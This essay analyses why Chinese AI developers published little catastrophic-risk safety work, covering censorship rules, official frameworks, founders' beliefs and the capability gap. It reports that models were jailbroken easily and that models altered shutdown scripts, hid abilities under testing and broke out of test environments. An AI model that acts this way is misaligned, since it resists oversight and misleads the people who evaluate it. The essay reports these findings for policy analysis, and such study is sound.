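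CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found a different pattern, with the model about as heavily censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528 in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot sells to programmers abroad, and Chinese law protects the public in mainland China, so this is roughly what one would expect from a company that did little more than the law required.

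Hosted services add another layer of control. According to Lingua Sinica, DeepSeek's website answers questions about Tiananmen with an apology and an offer to talk about something else. The same model running on a user's own computer gives a longer answer that keeps to the leadership's priorities. The training behind those longer answers has inconsistent results. When Colville put his question about Uyghur exchange programmes to R1-0528 five times through another company's servers, it gave the official line three times. The other two times, it gave a fairly neutral answer and even recommended the World Uyghur Congress, an exile group that Beijing detests. Five attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that asking a question once is a poor way to test a model.

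People who download the weights can also undo the censorship training. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Under the standard, models that run on phones should now have keyword filters, but nobody has explained how a regulator could enforce such a rule on weights that anyone can copy.

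In a test closer to catastrophic risk, CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation also found that R1-0528, with a common jailbreak, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's hosted filter might have blocked some of these requests. But DeepSeek had passed China's launch process and helped write the standard behind it, and it still released a model whose refusals almost anyone could bypass. The process evidently does not require the kind of robustness that protects against misuse.

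### Guidance on weapons and loss of control

Chinese authorities have paid some attention to catastrophic risk. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as things to monitor. But the authorities have mostly addressed catastrophic risk through guidance, and a company that disregards guidance is not fined and can keep its service running. The main examples of this guidance are the three editions of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework.

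Version 1.0, from September 2024, warned that AI could make it easier to design and obtain nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also said AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. TC260 included in this voluntary guidance much the same risks that had been dropped from the draft security standard a few months earlier. This looks like a deliberate choice to discuss the risks without regulating them yet, though no official has said so.

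Version 2.0, from September 2025, kept both concerns and made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. It also acknowledged that people could misuse open-source models. Zhang and colleagues read it as groundwork for later rules, because it came with a scheme for grading risks by how capable a system is and how, where, and how widely people use it.

The latest edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), treats loss of control as something that has begun to happen. It cites reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to carry on with a task, models that hid their abilities after recognising a test, and models that broke out of their test environments into real outside systems to get better scores. The preface warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may be unable to foresee or control where this leads. The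 opening principles say that developers and governments should work towards agreed norms for catastrophic risks.

Version 3.0 has a new section on cyberattacks. TC260 warns that attackers can now carry out complex operations by giving instructions in plain language, and could build and spread cyberweapons that act on their own. It also warns that an agent with a legitimate goal might attack a system that stands in its way. TC260 acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models and that a developer has no way to fix every copy. Concordia AI's newsletter reported that the regulator also drew attention to biological risks that month.

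The binding filing rules require a developer to count keywords and update them every week, while the frameworks describe the risk that a model might help build a weapon and let the developer decide what to do about it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks and make developers adopt frontier safety policies.

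Zhang Linghan, a law professor listed among the standard's drafters, described the present arrangement similarly in an interview summarised by ChinAI. She said that frontier regulation in China doesn't require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

### CAICT's tests and priorities

The work of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, falls between the binding rules and the voluntary guidance. It designs tests, runs the industry alliance's safety pledges and helps set standards, but it can't block a launch. Its choice of what to measure is therefore a fair guide to what companies expect officials to care about.

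In its 2025 tests of 15 open-weight coding models, CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. Nine of the models came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. The published ratings don't name the models, but only four models rated better than medium, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk.

Concordia AI reported that people without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. Against more sophisticated prompts, the models refused less than 40% of the time. These tests of misuse took place before the 2026 changes, so a state body was already telling the industry that its coding models had a cyberattack problem, even though the launch rules didn't require companies to solve it.

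CAICT was much less worried about loss of control. Its November 2025 report ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology, and gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority. It ranked chatbot data leaks higher, at medium, because they are common, even though they do limited damage. That ordering depends on how much weight severity gets. If a disaster is a hundred times less likely than a leak but ten thousand times worse, its expected harm is a hundred times greater. CAICT did recommend long-term monitoring and technical preparation, but its ranking gives companies little reason to act quickly.

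According to the same report, foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. The report did not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had previously stressed them.

CAICT's interest in these subjects has gone up and down. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included a model's "appeal for power" and its hostility to humanity. By early 2025 its regular update covered only invented answers, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In February 2026 CAICT released a second version of the benchmark with a frontier safety section covering deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026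 covered only part of that list, and AI Safety in China could not tell when the rest would follow.

Not all parts of the state have moved together, either. In July 2026 another institute under the same ministry invited companies to help build a safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported that it would cover content safety, value alignment, fairness, privacy and similar matters, with 31 risks in five categories. The security standard has the same number of risks and categories, so the institute was probably working from the same list.

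### The law as a source of demand

The regulatory explanation makes two causal claims. The first is that the law creates the demand for content compliance, and the evidence for this is strong. The law specifies the required work in detail, officials check it before launch, and the effects appear where we would expect if the law were the cause. Chinese models differ most from foreign ones on sensitive political questions. DeepSeek's model is stricter on the company's website than when run from its weights, and Kimi is stricter in Chinese than in English.

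Customer demand does not explain these facts well. A programmer in Berlin gains nothing from a model that repeats the Chinese government's account of Xinjiang. A student in Chengdu may not want such a model either, but has few lawful alternatives. Some companies that buy chatbots for their own customers do want politically safe answers, but that is because they too could get into trouble under the law.

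Regulation explains DeepSeek's behavior abroad less well. The law does not require the company to give slanted answers to English speakers who run DeepSeek's weights outside China, yet CAISI and Pan and Xu found slant or extra refusals there too. The most likely reason is cost, since a company that trains one model for every market will carry behavior from its Chinese service into the others unless it works to separate them. Kimi's results suggest that a company can largely separate them if it tries.

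This part of the explanation also indirectly weakens the claim about commercial demand, because the law compels some of what looks like a company's investment in safety. The part of refusal training that the CAC focuses on should therefore not count as proof of what the market pays for.

### Whether the law crowds out other safety work

The second causal claim is that content rules made catastrophic-risk work less likely. It is not enough to show that Chinese law did not require such work, because companies could still have chosen to do it. For the claim to be true, the rules must have hindered the work, and there are two main suggestions for how they might have done so.

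One is that compliance uses up the people who would otherwise do other safety work, but the standard's minimum workload is only about six months' work for one person. This assumes that a developer writes 10,000 questions at five minutes each (about 830 hours), judges 1,600 answers at two minutes each (53 hours) and checks 4,000 pieces of training data at one minute each (67 hours). A companion standard on data labelling requires at least 200 training examples for each of the 31 risks, or 6,200 in all. Regulators cut the share of labelled data that must concern safety from 30% in the draft to 3% in the final version.

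The burden is heavier than this, because companies must also monitor live conversations, update the lists and possibly retrain the model several times to satisfy officials. Two months is also a long time for a filing process in an industry that releases models every few months. Alibaba can easily handle this work. DeepSeek and Moonshot are much smaller, and the same few engineers may do all their safety training. But people who write questions about separatism usually can't judge a virology protocol, so freeing them from this work would not give either company a biosecurity team.

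Compliance may even make work on catastrophic risks cheaper. A company that has filed will already have question banks, trained labellers, classifiers and a routine for retesting after each update. Adding a few hundred expert questions on pathogens to that system would cost less than building one from scratch.

The other suggestion is that companies learn from the system to wait for instructions. When an official decides what counts as safe, a manager who funds tests that nobody requested spends money and gets no credit. Publishing the results could even be dangerous, because a company that announces its model can help with cyberattacks is also telling the regulator who controls its launch. In describing the system, Zhang Linghan assumes that researchers will take the initiative, but the filing process rewards them for getting past an examiner.

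This explanation is plausible and fits the impression Graylin and colleagues formed in Shanghai that labs tended to treat safety as a compliance obligation. It could also explain why DeepSeek reportedly tested for self-replication and cyberattacks without publishing anything. A developer could give the state results it wanted to keep from the public, since the Interim Measures require inspectors to keep commercial secrets confidential.

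But the companies did receive instructions of a sort. In February 2024, TC260-003 told providers to watch for deception, self-replication and weapons. Two editions of the Governance Framework followed, and CAICT reported weak defences against cyber misuse. Up to mid-2026 the companies published little in response. If they were waiting for instructions, it was for ones that carried penalties, and a company that didn't care about catastrophic risk would have behaved the same way. Their limited response is therefore poor evidence that regulation had changed their habits.

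The evidence from 2026 is mixed. DeepSeek's risk policy came out about three months after Framework 3.0, which is consistent with companies following official signals. But Zhipu tested GLM-5.3 for dangerous capabilities in August, before the framework appeared. Companies may also have been preparing for a law. In July the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, promised to speed up work on AI legislation, according to the digest by Merits & Tree.

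American developers are a harder case for this explanation. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier safety framework, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such frameworks, wasn't signed until September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. These companies did the work for about two years without a law requiring it, so the lack of a legal requirement can't by itself explain why Chinese companies did so little.

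A defender of the regulatory explanation could reply that American companies were under political pressure too. In July 2023, seven of them promised the White House that they would test their models for biological and cyber risks, perhaps hoping to avoid stricter measures. This reply has some merit, but Chinese companies also received official warnings and signed pledges, so nonbinding pressure existed in both countries and led to different results. The defender then has to argue that such pressure works less well where binding rules already set companies' priorities. That may be true, but nobody has shown it. Testing it would require comparing companies with similar beliefs and similar models under different laws.

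Differences between Chinese developers are also a problem for this explanation. Alibaba and Zhipu both filed under the Interim Measures and helped write TC260-003. Yet Zhipu ran dangerous-capability tests on GLM-5.3, while Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max without a technical report or a model card. A law that applies equally to both can explain a common minimum, but not how far either company goes beyond it.

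## The case that ideas, people and culture explain the pattern

Companies under the same law can still differ if their leaders hold different views about what AI might do. According to this explanation, catastrophic-risk work across the industry starts with people who already believe in the danger, and Chinese companies had few of them.

Writers often use "culture" to cover three separate claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. The first is that the Chinese public and officials don't take catastrophe from AI seriously, so nobody expects companies to. The second is that the founders and early staff did not come from a community that worried about catastrophe. The third is that nobody outside the companies paid for research on these risks, so there were few specialists to hire.

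### What the public thinks

Chinese people are unusually positive about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Two years earlier the figures were 78% and 35%. Ipsos cautions that its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the population, so the country as a whole may be less enthusiastic.

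The question was also about products, and someone can be glad of a translation app and still fear that a terrorist will use AI to design a virus. Optimism about AI in China also coexists with anxiety about jobs, a point that came up when Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, appeared on *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

It is unclear how public opinion would affect a company's research plans. Worried Americans can sue, lobby or fund a campaign group. In China, experts can offer advice and citizens can voice concerns online, but according to an article in Lawfare, they don't form independent centres of pressure. Even if the Chinese public had been frightened, companies' plans might therefore not have changed much.

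### What officials think

Officials' beliefs matter more, because officials can make companies act. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) contrasts Silicon Valley, where computer scientists have nightmares about an AI that nobody can stop, with Beijing, where the response could be to pull the plug, black out the internet and round up those responsible. Someone who trusts the state to do this has less reason to demand tests for loss of control in advance. That response would not work well against an open-weight model running on thousands of computers abroad.

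In September 2026 several American AI leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Lee, who works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that Americans debate how to balance safety against speed, while the Chinese debate how to spread AI quickly without weakening the Communist Party's hold on information and social order.

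Her main evidence is an essay published that month by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. It lists six categories of AI risk, starting with political security, which includes the danger that a convincing fake video of a leader could set off unrest. Chen proposed stronger Party leadership, better monitoring and home-grown technology, but did not call for a slowdown. Meanwhile, the government's "AI+" programme aims to raise the adoption of smart devices and AI agents above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

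But officials can reject a slowdown without denying the risk. President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" in the same month, and few people would take that as the view of American culture. Beijing also suspected that the proposal was meant to hold China back, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Chinese regulators were already planning for loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces their warnings to 2024 and describes joint guidelines from May 2026, which require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

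President Xi Jinping told the Shanghai conference in July that AI should always remain under human control. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert commentary from Stanford, calls the speech his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment in the sense that safety researchers mean. Lee also asks whose control Xi has in mind.

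The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which adds to the confusion. A manager told to improve *anquan* can comply by improving a keyword filter, and the ambiguity may help a company pass off content compliance as safety work in general. But Chinese has a separate word for losing control, *shikong*, and the regulators' frameworks use it, so anyone who read them would have come across the idea.

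### What leading scientists think

Some of China's most senior AI scientists have worried about these risks for years. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay based largely on Chinese-language speeches and papers, examines three of the most vocal.

Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he wrote that machines might surpass the human brain and hoped that a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than people. By 2021 he and six colleagues had published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which had alarmed many people in Silicon Valley. In 2023 Huang signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Two years later he said that people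 should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. But BAAI has not produced much safety research, so a leader's worry doesn't automatically lead to spending on safety.

Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, believes that safety and capability should improve at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the 45° line that equal progress would trace on a graph of the two. Unlike Huang, he has committed substantial resources to the idea.

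Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, who helped found AI research in China, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of AI while its intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are hard to predict and direct. At the time, he dismissed the risk of people using AI to create weapons and thought deepfake fraud was more pressing. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

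These three are not a representative sample, and the Party limits what they can say. But they made most of these remarks in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they were probably not performing for foreigners.

The founders of at least two of the four companies must have known these ideas. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor behind Zhipu, led BAAI's early language-model project, Wudao, and Yang Zhilin worked on it before he started Moonshot. BAAI's head wrote about the dangers of AGI. The founders may not have been convinced, but that is harder to measure than whether they had encountered the ideas.

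### How the scientists got an institute

The scientists' concern produced an organisation, though outside the companies. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* how a small group created the China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA. The group included Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour; Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the government; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yao warned as starkly as anyone in California, saying "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" at the Shanghai conference in 2024.

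In 2021 an advisory body that Xue chaired published ethical norms requiring that AI always stay under human control. Two years later, leading Chinese academics signed an international statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, government bodies to test advanced models. Yao, Xue and their allies wanted China to have one too.

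Several Chinese panellists backed the idea at a BAAI conference in June 2024. A month later the Party leadership included a system for supervising AI safety among its goals for the next five years, but did not specify which risks the system should cover. Would-be national institutes then appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and several websites were presented as the real institute's. CnAISDA debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

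CnAISDA is a coalition of universities, state-backed laboratories and institutes under the industry ministry, an arrangement that spared the government from choosing among them. Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, whereas CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget and used Tsinghua's address and telephone number. That had not changed by October 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues conclude that its main job is to represent China abroad, and that the government probably backed it more to take part in global talks than out of fear of catastrophe.

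CnAISDA is strong evidence that these ideas had reached people with access to China's leaders well before 2026. It did not bring the ideas into the companies, because it neither included commercial developers nor had the means to test their models. Some of its members reached developers in other ways. CAICT helped launch the domestic safety pledge of December 2024, and two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments on the sidelines of the Paris summit. But signing is easy and does not ensure that a company follows through, as Zhipu's missed deadline showed.

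### What the founders set out to do

Several founders of the leading Western laboratories said they were worried about the dangers of AI long before they had a product to sell. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Sam Altman wrote in early 2015, months before he helped start OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Before Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company, several had written well-known papers on AI safety.

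| Developer | Start | Stated aim | Catastrophe as a prominent motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Solve intelligence, then use it to solve other problems | Yes, for Legg |
| OpenAI | 2015 | AI that benefits all of humanity | Yes |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Reliable AI that people can interpret and steer | Yes |
| Zhipu | 2019 | Make machines think like humans | No |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 2023 | Models for a cloud-computing business, and later superintelligence | No |
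| DeepSeek | 2023 | AGI, pursued largely out of curiosity | No |
| Moonshot | 2023 | AGI, through the best conversion of energy into intelligence | No |

The Chinese companies were ambitious. Liang Wenfeng clearly believed in AGI, although several experts long insisted that China's government and laboratories did not really believe in it (Thompson, 2026, *How China Thinks About AI*). In interviews with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2023 and 2024, he talked about AGI, curiosity and his wish for China to contribute original research instead of following others. He did not give the dangers of very powerful AI as a reason for building it.

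Liang rarely speaks in public, and the clearest warning published under his name is technical. Thorbecke notes that a recent DeepSeek paper Liang co-wrote, presumably the one about its sandboxes, calls agents' behaviour "untrustworthy". Other DeepSeek staff have said more about AI's effects on society. Chen Deli, a senior researcher, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years, and that technology companies would then have to act as defenders.

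In September 2026 another DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, explained in a widely read blog post why he had joined. Irene Zhang translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Liu fears a future in which a few technology companies keep the best AI models for themselves and everyone else has to settle for weak ones. He doesn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to share, so he works for a company that publishes powerful models and makes them cheap. He also thinks rival models would advance even if he slowed down.

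Liu therefore fears a kind of disaster, but his remedy is to release the weights, whereas someone worried about biological weapons would want to test the model first and perhaps never release it. If his colleagues think as he does, DeepSeek not only lacked ideas that might have led to safety research but also had a principled reason to publish quickly. OpenAI's founders had a similar fear of concentrated power in 2015, which is partly why the company has "open" in its name. But Liu is only one researcher, and open weights also suit a challenger that needs users, so his post doesn't show why DeepSeek's managers chose them.

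Irene Zhang traces the earnestness of the American debate partly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. She writes that Chinese readers follow much of the same discussion but tend to look for a business interest or an anti-China plot behind it. That suspicion may have made safety arguments less persuasive in Chinese laboratories, particularly when those arguments came from companies that also favoured export controls.

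### Who paid for the research

In the West, a few wealthy people supported this work before there was much of a market for AI. Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, worth $124 million, in 2021. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) also names employees of the leading laboratories and the OpenAI Foundation as current funders, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily invested in AI too. Western safety research therefore depends increasingly on AI companies' commercial success, even where no customer asked for the research.

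China has little equivalent. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) quotes an essay by Nick Corvino that describes independent safety researchers as having "basically no money". Corvino studies China, AI and biosecurity at the Carnegie Endowment, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Nick Corvino*. Nobody seems to have quantified these researchers' funding. Concordia AI reported in 2024 that Chinese experts were discussing minimum levels of funding for safety research, and its newsletter covered safety funding again in October 2026.

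China has plenty of charitable money. Its social organisations and Red Cross bodies received about 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. Spending 0.5% of that research money on AI safety would have given the field 73 million yuan, or about $10 million. But companies gave 77% of all donations and individuals only 22%, whereas Western safety funding began with a few individuals who had unusual convictions. Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap, because they must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project has to pass through that partner's bank account.

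Chinese researchers have nevertheless published more work on frontier AI safety. EconoTimes reports that Concordia counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Of the 28 main research groups, 20 are at universities. The shortage of private money has not stopped the research, but it has probably limited the number of people who could publish an embarrassing finding about a developer without depending on the state or on customers for funding.

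The companies also didn't need philanthropists to pay for their own tests. Zhipu, for example, could have used the money it raised from its listing. A lack of donations could still have left them with few specialists to hire, but that would better explain why a company made slow progress than why it didn't start.

### Making culture testable

Culture is a risky explanation because people can fit it to almost any result, and a useful explanation has to rule something out. Someone can cite Chinese pragmatism to explain why Chinese companies published few dangerous-capability evaluations, but if the companies had published hundreds, someone could have cited a Chinese respect for order.

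Developers from the same country behave differently, which is evidence against national attitudes as the main cause. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* argues that most of the safety gap between American and Chinese developers disappears when OpenAI and Anthropic are excluded. Its evidence is Concordia's scores for 47 models and attempts by Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI to break models' safeguards. These measure how safely models behave rather than how much research their developers publish, but national attitudes should affect both.

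National attitudes should also change slowly. In the Ipsos surveys, the gap between Chinese and American optimism was 43 points in 2022 and 44 in 2024. Chinese culture can't have changed much between the spring and October 2026, yet that October ByteDance's research unit, Seed, created an Alignment & Preparedness team and began a worldwide search for ten researchers. It said it did so because its models were becoming more capable, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The team is the first such department at a leading Chinese laboratory, according to a Chinese report cited in Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026).

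Defenders of the explanation can drop the claim about national culture and keep the one about founders' beliefs. This is a much better position because founders leave dated documents. A researcher can sort companies by what their founders wrote before the first product, and only then look at what each company did. If the explanation is right, companies whose founders worried about catastrophic risk should work on it before customers, laws or dangerous models give them any other reason to.

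DeepMind and OpenAI took up AI safety before either had a chatbot to sell. In 2017 DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small game worlds that test, among other things, whether an agent will let people switch it off. In 2018 OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. No law required this work, and no model of the time could have caused mass harm. Since customer demand, regulation and closeness to dangerous capabilities don't explain the work, it is the best evidence that ideas can matter by themselves.

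Modern preference tuning also began partly as safety research, at OpenAI and DeepMind in 2017. It later became a standard way to make chatbots pleasant to use. The Chinese companies adopted the method once it had proved its commercial value, and did not need to share the safety concerns behind it.

However, these three companies aren't independent trials. OpenAI's founders were reacting partly to DeepMind, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Tallinn invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. Something else about this small social circle might explain its members' behaviour. Worried founders also don't guarantee strong safeguards. Gleave found Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok easier to break than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, even though DeepMind builds Gemini and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has warned about AI for more than a decade.

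DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance all began new work on catastrophic risk in 2026 without new founders, so a founder's worry can't be necessary for such work. It may only affect which companies start early. That would still matter a great deal if the early starters are the ones who work out how to do the tests.

Ideas are harder to separate from technical progress. People who thought early that AI would become extremely powerful had reason both to worry about it and to start building it, so the same belief could have put a company at the frontier and made it cautious. DeepSeek is a useful case because Liang believed in AGI but had not stated this worry. His company came close to the frontier in 2025 and still published very little on catastrophic risk until late 2026. This suggests that ambition alone does not produce such work, though DeepSeek was still behind the leaders and could reasonably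 have thought that their models were the most dangerous.

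## The case that distance from the frontier explains the pattern

A developer that trails the leaders by several months can expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in another developer's model. If an American laboratory finds that its new model can break into computer networks, the follower hears about the danger before it has a comparable model, and can read how the laboratory tested for that ability. Until then, the follower's managers can reasonably spend their money on catching up.

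Testing is also a bigger burden for a follower than for a leader. Two extra weeks of tests widen a three-month gap by about 15%, and the tests require chips that a Chinese company may not have. So the four companies might have published little on catastrophic risk even if their customers, regulators and founders had all cared about it.

This charitable explanation predicts that a company will begin work on catastrophic risks when its own models become dangerous, whoever buys them.

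### Xu's argument

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, made a version of this argument at the company's annual conference in September 2026. He told reporters that American developers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how capable their models are, and that they may perceive risks Chinese developers cannot. According to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026), he said Chinese developers may need to "speed up their pace" until they feel those risks too, while balancing development against risk.

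Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the equipment for training advanced models, so Xu has an interest in Chinese laboratories going faster. But Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab made much the same observation. *'Speed up their pace'* (Stan, 2026) quotes her as saying that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier.

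Events in November gave the observation some support. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused the training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, in the business newspaper Yicai). Chinese developers have no access to models like these, so they can't examine whatever worried OpenAI and Anthropic.

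Xu's premise is more convincing than his conclusion. If Chinese developers can't yet see a danger in their own models, that helps explain why they haven't studied it, but that doesn't justify hurrying towards the danger. A developer can write a test for a capability before any of its models has it.

### How far behind the companies are

Researchers usually express the gap as the number of months between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October, the research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, had found a gap about twice as long in cybersecurity.

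Both estimates leave out whatever the American laboratories have built but not released, so the gap Xu had in mind is probably longer. The gap also varies by task. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's general index, level with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and tied with Kimi K3 for first among open-weight models (IT之家, *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御*, 2026). On CyberGym, which tests finding software vulnerabilities, Zhipu reported a score of 84.5 for GLM-5.3, slightly ahead of both American models. It was still behind them at turning a vulnerability into a working attack (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

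In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 arrived in August with strong abilities of the same kind. Defenders therefore had about four months' head start.

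Open-weight developers face two frontiers, one for closed models and one for open ones. Suppose an attacker rates a closed model's help at 80 out of 100 but gets past its safeguards on one attempt in ten. The expected help is 8. An open-weight model rated at 60, whose safeguards fail nine times in ten, gives an expected 54. A new open-weight model rated at 65, with equally weak safeguards, raises that to 58.5. The new model makes the attacker better off even though it is 15 points behind the closed leader.

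Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The team works for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, but the US government's CAISI had already assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Being three or six months behind OpenAI is therefore much less reassuring if the company publishes its weights. By the summer of 2026, Zhipu and Moonshot were setting the open-weight frontier.

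### Whether they had computing power to spare

Chinese developers do face a shortage of chips. American export controls keep the best Nvidia chips out of China, and Xu told reporters that Huawei couldn't make enough AI computing equipment to meet domestic demand. A laboratory short of chips has to take those for any large safety project from training or from paying customers.

Basic dangerous-capability tests are not large projects, though. Testing a model on 1,000 dangerous tasks, ten times each, at five points during training would take 50,000 runs. Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes while training and evaluating K3, so these runs would have added about 0.1%. DeepSeek's platform runs about three million sandboxes a day on a single unit and could complete them in about 24 minutes. Even if each dangerous task used 20 times as much computing as an ordinary one, the tests would add only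 about 2% to Moonshot's total.

Other safety work does use a lot of computing. To learn whether removing some data from training makes a model less dangerous, a developer may have to train a second version. A classifier that reads every customer's conversation needs chips running constantly. A shortage of computing helps explain why Chinese companies trail the frontier, and it could also explain why they do little of this research, but it is a poor excuse for not running tests.

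### The measures of August to November

If companies adopt safety measures because their models are close to being dangerous, new measures should follow soon after a jump in dangerous capability and address the area where the jump took place. The companies with the most dangerous models should also adopt measures first.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Measure | What had happened to its models |
|---|---|---|---|
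| August | Zhipu | Held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of extra safety tests | Large jump in cyberattack skills |
| August | ByteDance | Formed an AI data and safety department | No link to a dangerous capability |
| October | ByteDance | Created an Alignment & Preparedness team | Company cited growing capability |
| October | Moonshot | Removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training | Very large jump in hacking score |
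| November | DeepSeek | Commissioned assessment of V4 Pro published | Below the best open-weight models in every area tested |

Zhipu fits best. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security holes than planned and needed hardening first. Cornelißen reproduces the scores from the model card, where Zhipu wrote that these skills had developed faster than it expected:

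| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding vulnerabilities) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting them) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 |

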